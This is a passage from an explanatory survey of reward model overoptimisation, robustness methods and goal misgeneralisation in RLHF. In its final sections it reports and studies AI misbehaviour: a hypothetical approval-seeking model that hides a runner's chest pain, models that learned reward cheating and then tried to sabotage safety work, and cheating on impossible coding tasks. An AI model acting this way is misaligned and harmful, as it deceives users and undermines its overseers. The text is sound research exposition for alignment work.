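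A high score on any of these does not guarantee a good policy, partly because accuracy does not measure the size of the score differences. A second reward model that ranked every pair the same way as the first, but with differences a tenth as large, would have the same accuracy. But the lead of 0.8 that made A about 3,000 times as likely as B at $\beta = 0.1$ would shrink to 0.08, making A only 2.2 times as likely. A smaller $\beta$ would correct this only if the differences had shrunk by the same factor for every prompt. Pukdee and colleagues cite recent findings that rewards with a higher variance train a policy more effectively.

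RewardBench 2 compared reward models' benchmark scores with their results in use. The scores predicted well how good a reward model would be at choosing the best of many responses. They predicted the results of policy training with PPO less reliably. Those results were worse when the reward model and the policy had started from different base models, so a developer cannot choose a reward model by its score alone.

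Two comparisons of ordinary reward models with more robust ones suggest that robustness is useful in practice. Le and colleagues had reward models choose the best of four UltraFeedback responses, and anchoring improved the choice by an average of 2.2 points over the plain student. In *reWordBench*'s experiments, training a reward model to score paraphrases consistently led to outputs that a language model judged better in up to 59 per cent of cases. Neither study tests whether ranking many reward models by benchmark score gives the same order as ranking the policies they produce.

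### Keeping a batch of scores centred on zero

Hong and colleagues tried to improve robustness through the training loss. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and multiplies it by a list of weights $w$ to get the score:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) = \|w\|\,\|h(x,y)\|\cos\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the two lists. They found that the length of $w$ stayed near 1 throughout training. To widen the gap between a chosen and a rejected response, training mostly pushed their hidden states further apart, and the lengths of the hidden states became more varied. Hong and colleagues argue that this spread is the main cause of overfitting, since an unusually long hidden state can give unfamiliar text an extreme score.

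Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss. For a batch of $B$ comparisons, it is the square of the average score:

$$L_{\text{BSR}} = \left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i}) + r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\right)^2.$$

Suppose a batch has two comparisons, one with scores of 5 and 3, the other with scores of 1 and −1. The average score is 2, so the penalty is 4. Subtracting 2 from all four scores removes the penalty but keeps the difference within each comparison the same, so the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change.

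The penalty fixes what the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free, which is the general level of the scores. Write $m_i$ for the midpoint of the two scores in comparison $i$. Over random batches, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{BSR}}] = \big(\mathbb{E}[m_i]\big)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m_i)}{B}.$$

It therefore discourages very different score levels across prompts, though only weakly when batches are large. It doesn't directly limit the difference between the two scores in a pair. Scores of 10 and −10, for example, have a midpoint of zero and incur no penalty. If the method stops a single label from driving two scores apart, it can only do so indirectly, through the hidden states.

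Hong and colleagues nevertheless report better accuracy in all four of their generalisation tests. The regularised models also had hidden states of similar length across the four. With 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on the Skywork data, the penalty raised accuracy on difficult comparisons in RM-Bench by more than 5 per cent. A policy trained against the regularised reward model wrote answers 40 per cent shorter and had a 7 per cent higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat responses with an automatic judge. This suggests that the reward model had relied less on length. These results show that the penalty helped, but are weaker evidence for the explanation, because the penalty changes the levels of the scores as well as the hidden states.

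The benefit may depend on the model and the exact penalty. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for text and images, tested a similar term at weights up to 0.1 and left it out of the standard recipe. Its version squares the sum of the two scores in each comparison before averaging. For two comparisons with midpoints of 2 and −2, this gives a penalty of 16, whereas the version of Hong and colleagues gives zero because the midpoints cancel. The *BaseReward* penalty is stricter because it pushes every prompt towards the same level, so leaving it out does not refute the batch-wise version.

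### Evening out performance across inferred groups

Another remedy keeps the reward model unchanged but alters how the policy learns from it. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) observe that policy training makes quick gains on easy prompts and neglects hard ones. A rule that works only on easy prompts may be a shortcut, so they reward the policy for doing about equally well on easy and hard prompts.

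Group-robust training needs to know which group each example belongs to. This method infers the groups during training, in alternating steps:

1. A classifier attached to the critic, the part of PPO that predicts future reward, divides the policy's responses into two groups. It learns to make the difference in average reward between the groups as large as possible.
2. The policy trains to raise its average reward while reducing that difference. With average rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the two groups, it maximises $\bar{R} - \beta_{\text{group}}\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, R_2)$, where $\bar{R}$ is the overall average.

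If the groups are the same size and their average rewards are 3 and 1, the overall average is 2 and the variance is 1. With $\beta_{\text{group}} = 1$, the objective is 1. A policy that gets 2.2 and 1.6 has a slightly lower average, 1.9, but a much higher objective, 1.81. The objective can also favour levelling down. Average rewards of 1 and 1 give the same value as 3 and 1, although neither group has gained.

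Zheng and colleagues also vary the KL penalty, multiplying it by the probability that a response belongs to the higher-scoring group. A response with a probability of 0.9 gets 90% of the penalty, and one with a probability of 0.2 gets 20%. This gives the policy more freedom to improve where its rewards are low. But a low reward may mean either that the policy is answering badly or that the prompt is unfamiliar and the reward model is giving good answers low scores. In the second case, the method weakens the penalty where the reward is least reliable.

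In tests with Llama 2 7B, human judges preferred the new method's responses to harmful prompts 38.7 per cent of the time and those of PPO with an ordinary KL penalty 25.8 per cent of the time, and rated the rest as ties. They also preferred the new method to PPO on requests for help (28.5 to 10.8 per cent) and on summaries (37.1 to 20.2 per cent). Its lead over DPO on harmful prompts was smaller (30.5 to 26.5 per cent). Most of the benefit came from evening out the groups. Zheng and colleagues found that, without that step, the method had almost no advantage over PPO on harmful prompts when GPT-4 was the judge.

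They then tested the method on harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, neither of which had appeared in training. GPT-4 usually favoured the method by a wider margin than on familiar data. The most striking change was against PPO without a KL penalty, which won 32.2 per cent of comparisons on familiar summaries but only 12.8 per cent on the news articles. Because win rates compare two policies, part of the change may come from the baseline getting worse. PPO without the penalty was already unstable in their dialogue experiments and tended to produce meaningless text.

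## How training on a flawed reward changes the policy

A held-out test weights each of a reward model's errors by how often the misjudged response appears in the test data. Policy training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those the reward model scores too highly. An error too rare to affect test accuracy can therefore determine what the policy writes.

### One overrated response in a thousand

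The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one in a thousand of the language model's answers tells the runner to get a painkilling injection and race. The reward model gives this answer the top score but ranks all the others perfectly.

If the test pairs answers at random, only 0.2 per cent of comparisons include the injection answer, so the reward model is at least 99.8 per cent accurate. A test set of 500 comparisons would contain one of these on average, and more than a third of test sets that size would contain none.

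Best-of-$n$ sampling returns the injection answer whenever it appears among the $n$ candidates, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$. Suppose the true quality of the other answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the injection answer has a true quality of −3.

| Responses sampled | Chance of returning the injection answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
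| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −0.7 |

Going from 10 samples to 100 still improves the average result, because the better ordinary answers outweigh the occasional injection. With 1,000 samples, it is worse than an answer picked at random. The reward model and its test accuracy are the same in every row.

### What a low average error guarantees

Lukas, a co-author of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), explains a general version of this problem in a post on the forum LessWrong. The results concern regret, which measures how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best one:

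$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max J - J(\pi)}{\max J - \min J}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected true reward, and the maximum and minimum are over all policies, so regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Suppose true rewards range from 0 to 1, and the reward model is correct except that it scores the injection answer slightly above 1 instead of 0. Its average error is about 0.001, but a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer has a regret of 1.

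Lukas and colleagues call a training distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below $\varepsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$. Any distribution that includes every possible response is safe for a small enough $\varepsilon$, but the error their guarantee allows is proportional to the probability of the rarest response. If that probability is one in a billion, the guarantee requires an average error below a billionth of the range of rewards, which no developer could reach. They prove that their limit is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the best possible.

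For any fixed $\varepsilon$, a distribution is unsafe if there is a bad policy whose responses make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the training data. Lukas gives the example of bomb-making instructions with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could give this style the highest score with little effect on its average error. Regularisation such as a KL penalty does not rule this out, although the responses may then have to be even rarer. Without regularisation, enough bad styles can make every distribution unsafe. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent and there are 100 bad styles that do not overlap, at least one must make up 1 per cent of the data or less.

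Lukas stresses that this is a worst-case result. A single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if training is very unlikely to produce that model. The theorem doesn't account for how real reward models generalise. One that has learned to penalise bomb-making instructions in twenty languages may well penalise them in a twenty-first. Lukas says that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many practical failures arise this way. The theorem shows that low average error alone can't guarantee safety, but experiments are needed to measure how much damage the remaining errors do.

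### Scoring a policy with the other half of the data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half and trained separate reward models, which they called preference models, on each half. They then trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the reward models from one half and scored them throughout training with the reward models from the other.

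The two reward models' scores agreed closely at first, but later the model that wasn't used to train the policy gave lower scores than the one that was. Larger reward models were less prone to this divergence.

The gap measures overfitting to a particular sample because the two models were trained on different comparisons from the same source. Each half contains its own accidents, such as a misread answer or a run of pairs in which the firmer response happened to win. Training the policy against one model favours responses which that model overrates because of accidents in its half. The other model isn't expected to overrate the same responses, so its score rises more slowly.

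The gap between the two models' scores leaves out errors that they share. Suppose that true quality varies between responses with a variance of 1, shared errors add a variance of 0.25, and errors specific to each model's half add another 0.25, all independent and normally distributed. When the training model scores responses 3 points above average, an average of 2 points come from true quality, 0.5 from shared errors and 0.5 from errors specific to its half. The other model scores the same responses 2.5 points above average, so the gap is 0.5, but the training model's scores overstate their quality by 1 point.

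Bai and colleagues acknowledged that correlated failures made the experiment inconclusive. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add that both models started from base models pretrained on the same data, which limits how differently they could fail.

The split could miss flaws shared by both halves of the data. In an earlier stage of the Anthropic project, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimised for harmlessness. When collecting harmlessness data, they had asked crowd workers to pick the more harmful response, so the data showed what to avoid but included few excellent replies to sensitive messages. Any random half of that data would have had the same gap.

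### How true quality rises and then falls

In the example with normal errors, true quality always rises with the score, at two thirds of the rate. Gao and colleagues found that true quality can also fall as the score rises. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard for true quality, and trained smaller models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its labels. As they optimised against a smaller model, the score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose and then fell.

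They fitted the curves with $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{o}} d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{o}}\log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in true reward. The constant $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta_{\text{o}}$ the later loss, and each method has its own values. $\beta_{\text{o}}$ is unrelated to the weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta_{\text{o}})$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{o}} = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of $d^2 = 6.25$. The divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it reaches 6.25 at about 1,400 samples.

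Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta_{\text{o}}$, so more optimisation was possible before quality fell. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-$n$ sampling using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Training on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models barely improved on chance. Four passes through the same data gave no better true score than one, whereas one pass through four times as much data did substantially better. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, and Aouad and colleagues set out to find one. Their square-root-of-log rule still fitted well when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But for their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for that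 exact curve.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of true reward. Correcting for response length during training did not prevent win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse.

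### Retraining on the new policy's responses

If the reward model misjudges responses because they are unfamiliar, a developer can collect comparisons of those responses and retrain it. Bai and colleagues did this repeatedly because they had little data on high-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta_{\text{o}}\, d \log k$ to the true reward, if the constants stay the same and the distances of the rounds sum to $d$. The rounds reduce the later loss but do not change the $\alpha$ term, so they do not remove ordinary noise in the scores.

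In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of its answers, and a new 70-million-parameter reward model was trained on those labels. A 410-million-parameter policy was then trained against the new reward model. The researchers varied three parts of this process.

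| Design choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the new reward model | Latest round only, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or all rounds combined | All rounds combined did best |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with averaged weights | Averaging scores or weights gave little or no gain over the latest model |
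| Starting point for the policy | Original model, previous round's policy, or a blend | The original model was most reliable |

Retraining made the reward models more robust. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive score even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

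Combining all the rounds also gave the reward model four times as many comparisons by the end, so its advantage may come simply from more data. Wolf and colleagues interpret it similarly.

Policies that had overoptimised were hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which limits how much later training can improve it. Blending the previous policy's weights with the weights it had started from brought steady gains on average, but did not repair the runs that had overoptimised most. Blending worked considerably better with a larger reward model of 160 million parameters, but restarting from the original model was the most stable choice at both sizes.

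These are very small models, and their labels came from another model. The results support keeping an early copy of the policy, but a large model could need quite a different number of rounds.

### A better predictor and a worse policy

More accurate reward models do not always train better policies. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a billion-parameter reward model to predict which Reddit comments would do well, using about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities. A comment counted as rewarding if its score was at least 40 per cent of its parent comment's. One version of the reward model received only the conversation, while another also received the community's name and the time of posting.

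The platform details improved prediction, raising the F1 score from 0.717 to 0.752 and the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random rewarding comment above a random unrewarding one, from 0.750 to 0.772. Scott and Roberts put the gains at about 3 to 4 per cent. They then used PPO to train two language models, Falcon 1B and Pythia 1B, against each version of the reward model.

| Measure | Falcon, before | Falcon, text only | Falcon, platform details | Pythia, before | Pythia, text only | Pythia, platform details |
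|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (higher is better) | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Stereotyping (lower is better) | −0.133 | −0.239 | −0.226 | −0.200 | −0.431 | −0.300 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.053 | −0.018 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

After training with the more accurate reward model, Falcon did worse on three of the four measures than it had before. Pythia's results were mixed, and its toxicity and sycophancy were lower than with the text-only version. Humour scores barely changed for either model. So higher reward model accuracy can accompany a worse policy, but testing two small models isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

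Scott and Roberts attribute the result to a shortcut. The community and time in which a comment was posted help predict its votes on Reddit, so a reward model can rely on them and learn less about what makes a reply suit its conversation. These clues also help the model predict votes on held-out Reddit comments, but they don't help it choose between two replies in an ordinary chatbot conversation.

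Even the text-only reward model had a fault that could not be found by measuring its accuracy on Reddit. Scott and Roberts trained six language models against it on ordinary chat data, and all six became less truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Scott and Roberts suggest that Reddit votes themselves favour engaging replies over accurate ones.

Two reward models can also be equally accurate and still lead to different policies. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size on the same data, varying only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. The models' accuracy on comparisons about summaries and helpfulness had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

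A developer choosing between these reward models would learn almost nothing from their test scores. Test accuracy is still useful for rejecting poor candidates, but to choose among good ones, the developer has to optimise against each and have people judge the resulting responses. Ideally, this is done at several levels of optimisation, because the best reward model for 10 samples may not be the best for 1,000.

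### What the KL penalty, ensembles and weight averaging correct

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct the reward model's mistaken scores. A policy that always gives a response with starting probability $q$ has a KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$, so its penalty is $\beta\log(1/q)$, or $6.9\beta$ for the injection answer. Suppose the reward model scores that answer 1 point higher than every other answer and scores all the others the same. The best policy then gives the injection answer 0.27 per cent of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 96 per cent of the time when $\beta = 0.1$.

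The penalty grows slowly as responses get rarer, and is only three times as large for a one-in-a-billion response as for a one-in-a-thousand response. Excellent responses get the same penalty as bad ones that are equally rare, so a developer who raises $\beta$ also gives up some real improvement.

The penalty can be too small to matter. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. They suspected it was unnecessary. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. The true score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, though they warned that this could depend on their training settings.

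In an ensemble, the developer trains several reward models and combines their scores for each answer, for example by taking the median or by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. Suppose five reward models each overrate one answer in a thousand, independently of one another. The median is too high only when at least three of them overrate the same answer, which happens for about one answer in 100 million. With 1,000 samples, the chance of picking an overrated answer falls from 63 per cent with one reward model to about 0.001 per cent with the median of five.

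Real reward models do not fail independently. If each model's error has variance $s^2$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of the average of $M$ models has variance

$$s^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big).$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 60 per cent of its original value, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 50.5 per cent. Adding models removes only error that the models don't share. If they all overrate the injection answer, its median score is too high as well, and best-of-1,000 sampling still returns it 63 per cent of the time.

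Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models led to better policies than single reward models did, and that they worked best when their members came from different pretraining runs. Models that shared a pretraining run were more likely to overrate the same responses. But even in the most varied ensembles, all the members were trained on the same comparisons, and they made similar mistakes about length and format. Combining their scores did not remove these mistakes. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote ones that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats.

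This may help explain why *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion. Its labels came from a large reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' work, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements. The large model's labels are correct by definition, so an ensemble trained on them cannot inherit a mistake that annotators share.

Weight averaging is an alternative that merges several reward models into one by averaging their parameters, so scoring a response takes one run instead of several. The merged model would give exactly the same scores as averaging the original models' outputs if they differed only in a linear scoring layer, but the match is only approximate in a full network. *UMM-RM* (2025) credits earlier work with using this method to make reward models more reliable on unfamiliar data. But because it leaves a single score,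 the developer can no longer penalise responses on which the original models disagreed. It also keeps any error that all of them had learned. Wolf and colleagues found little difference between averaging weights and averaging scores, and at the smaller reward-model size neither matched retraining on all the comparisons.

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use an ensemble of reward models to find comparisons that people should label. One language model writes a response on which the reward models are likely to agree, and another writes an alternative that makes them disagree as much as possible. In small experiments with a simulated annotator, the two language models produced more pairs on which the ensemble both disagreed strongly and got the preference wrong. Formenti and colleagues note that the reward models can also agree on a wrong preference.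 A search for disagreement would miss those pairs, so annotators would have to find them another way, such as by checking a random sample of the policy's highest-scoring responses.

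## Aligned behaviour outside the situations it was trained in

A policy can behave badly in a new situation even if every reward it received in training was correct. Suppose the runner stops asking for advice and instead gives the model access to her email and race entries. In training, the model only answered questions in a chat, where it learned to tell people with chest pain to see a doctor. It now finds an email in which she mentions chest pain, and a form that confirms her place in Saturday's race.

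### Three ways to get it wrong

The model might confirm her place because it doesn't know that chest pain during exercise can be a sign of heart trouble. In that case, it lacks an ability the situation requires, and it would also fail if she asked about the pain directly.

The model might instead be able to state this in a chat but fill in the form anyway, because the restraint it learned while answering questions does not carry over to filling in forms.

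The model might also have learned to aim for approval instead of keeping people healthy. Annotators approved of warnings about chest pain, so either goal would have led to the same answers in training. But this runner hopes to race, so a model that aims for approval might confirm her place and send her a cheerful race plan that doesn't mention her chest pain.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They argue that this can be more dangerous than losing those abilities, because a competent system can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one only causes accidents.

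Asking the model about chest pain in a chat would show whether it has the knowledge. It is harder to tell whether the model lacks a restraint or has a wrong goal, because either could explain a single confirmed form. A developer would have to check whether the model also takes other steps that serve the suspected goal, such as hiding the email. The distinction also depends partly on how the behaviour is described, since "be careful in chats" is itself a rule that fits the training data.

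### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' clearest demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and none for anything else, exactly as the researchers intended. In training, the coin always sat beside the wall at the right-hand end, so running to the end earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

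Success rates can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 such levels still got the moved coin 59 per cent of the time, but a baseline agent got it 55.5 per cent of the time. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

To separate a wrong goal from a lost ability, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

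$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R P(\tau \mid R)\,P(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d P(\tau \mid d)\,P(d).$$

One test for goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of an agent's path. The first adds up how probable the path is if the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, and the second does the same for fixed rules of movement $d$ that involve no goal. If the agent earns little reward and the first figure is larger, its goal has misgeneralised. In a small grid maze, one policy reliably went to where the goal had been in training, and its path was about 8 million times as probable under the first explanation. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere, and the method gave it only a 7 per cent chance of having a goal. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and soon becomes impractical in complex environments, so nobody could apply it directly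 to a language model.

The CoinRun agent's policy and critic learned different wrong goals. The critic, PPO's predictor of future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent reached it in 114 trials, and every time it ran straight through and kept going right, away from those positions. Because the policy's goal can differ from the critic's, a policy can learn the wrong goal even from a critic that has learned the right one.

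### Why the feedback leaves the rule open

The argument from CoinRun also applies to language models. The feedback fits more than one rule, and training favours rules that are easier to learn and already more common in the model's behaviour. When those rules lead to different behaviour in a new situation, the policy may follow one that nobody intended.

As with the runner's pair, a single label can rest on several reasons, and *Beyond Preferences* (2026) notes that these can conflict. Theoretical guarantees usually assume that the training data are enough to distinguish between the possible rules. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy's generalisation gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ training examples, but only for a simple linear reward and if the data cover the relevant features. *Alignment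 via Generalization* (2026) treats each training requirement as a proxy for what the developer wants and studies how many proxies a learner must see to do well on the others. The answer always depends on assumptions about how the seen and unseen proxies are related.

An agent may learn a proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy is easier to learn. The proxy may depend on simpler features, or the agent may succeed at it more often. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half were useless.

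The effect of how common a rule already is has a neat mathematical form. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, imagine a model that picks one of several fixed policies at random each time it responds:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

Reinforcement learning changes only the numbers $\eta_i$, and so the weights $w_i$. If $r^*$ is the highest average reward that any policy earns in training and $\bar R$ is the current overall average, then two policies that both earn $r^*$ satisfy

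$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)\,(r^* - \bar R).$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $w_i$ is larger, so the policy that starts out more common keeps increasing its lead, even though both policies receive the same training reward.

Suppose the model starts with a weight of 50 per cent on a policy that gives reckless advice, 30 per cent on one that is careful only in chats and 20 per cent on one that is careful everywhere. Training consists of chats, in which careful answers earn 1 and reckless ones earn 0. When the reckless policy has fallen to 1 per cent, the policy that is careful only in chats has risen to 82 per cent, and the one that is careful everywhere has fallen to 17 per cent, even though its answers always earned 1.

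Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model that roughly chooses from a fixed stock of policies, which real language models do not do. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on two sets of answers to the same school science questions. As "Alice", the model answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. After training, it used each name about half the time and answered 40 per cent of questions correctly under either label. They then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy on those questions rose to 63 per cent, while its accuracy on questions labelled B fell to zero because it now nearly always answered as Alice.

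The questions were identical, so the model still had the ability to answer them. Barzdukas and colleagues found the same pattern in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and when they replaced the labels with two different kinds of test question. In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 brought no improvement on those from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks brought none on 2027 tasks. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would still see no improvement on the next year's. But the researchers had deliberately trained these conditional policies into the models, so their experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how often ordinary training causes them.

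Whether the rules lead to different behaviour depends on how people use the system. An agent that runs to the right will keep reaching the coin as long as the coin stays at the end of the level. A developer can rely on conditions staying the same for a narrow product, but much less for an assistant that millions of people use for whatever they like.

### What a pretrained model already knows

One reply is that CoinRun is a poor guide to language models. Its agent learned from the pixels of a single game, and nothing in those pixels marked a coin as more important than a wall. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing about health, honesty and harm, so it may learn the rule "keep her healthy" more easily than "be careful in chats".

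Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made an early and more general version of this claim. They assumed that, given enough labelled data, a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough, because most people can learn each other's intentions and because machine learning works well on fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between cats and dogs. But they acknowledged that existing methods worked poorly outside their training data.

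Some of the best evidence for the reply comes from training that went wrong. In the OpenAI paper *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which models learned one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, and then gave harmful advice or deceived people in unrelated areas. They also describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models first learned about ways to cheat on rewards and then trained on tasks that allowed cheating. The models learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began trying to sabotage safety work. In these cases the models seem to have learned a broader rule, though a harmful one, even though a narrow rule would have fitted the training data, as the reply predicts.

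Knowing a concept also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to apply it in training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about how the model should behave. The first copy's documents explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second copy's explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

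Both copies came from the same pretrained model, so they began with the same concepts. The documents determined which of those concepts the cheese chats reinforced. In terms of Barzdukas and colleagues' mixture, pretraining sets the starting weights. The reply is right that these may favour the intended rule, but they can also favour a different one.

### Evidence that good behaviour carries over

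In an early systematic test, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of using Llama 7B: training on demonstrations alone, training on demonstrations and then RLHF, and best-of-16 sampling from the demonstration model. They trained the summarisation models on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They tested instruction following on AlpacaEval's mixed user requests and on a harder set of multi-step requests. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer.

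RLHF beat training on demonstrations alone on every test, familiar or not. But every method did worse on news articles than on Reddit posts by about the same amount, so RLHF was better at summarising but no more robust to the change. By this measure it was no more robust on AlpacaEval either, though in direct comparisons its win rate over the demonstration model rose by about 3.5 points there. The requests with several steps were the only test where RLHF's performance fell much less than the demonstration model's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage grows with the size of the shift, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one test set.

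RLHF also made the outputs more alike. When the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, those from the RLHF model varied much less in wording and meaning than those from the demonstration model. Summaries of different posts were slightly more alike too. Raising the KL penalty should have kept the policy closer to the demonstration model, but it reduced both quality and variety. Some of this loss is avoidable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 14 to 18 per cent more diversity than ordinary PPO for two small Llama models on the same summarisation task, with a favourable balance between diversity and quality.

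Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction carry over to situations outside training. They had a language model write realistic conversations in 12 areas, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation tested one of 15 traits and came with criteria for a good answer. The researchers replaced 5 per cent of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations, then compared it with a model given the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

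The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, and its scores across all 53 were 9.1 points higher on average. It did significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. In a stricter test, all the added conversations were about health. That model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including one that tests whether a model cheats when given impossible coding tasks. Its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

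The improvement depended on the rewards. With the original rewards, seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly. None did when Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions.

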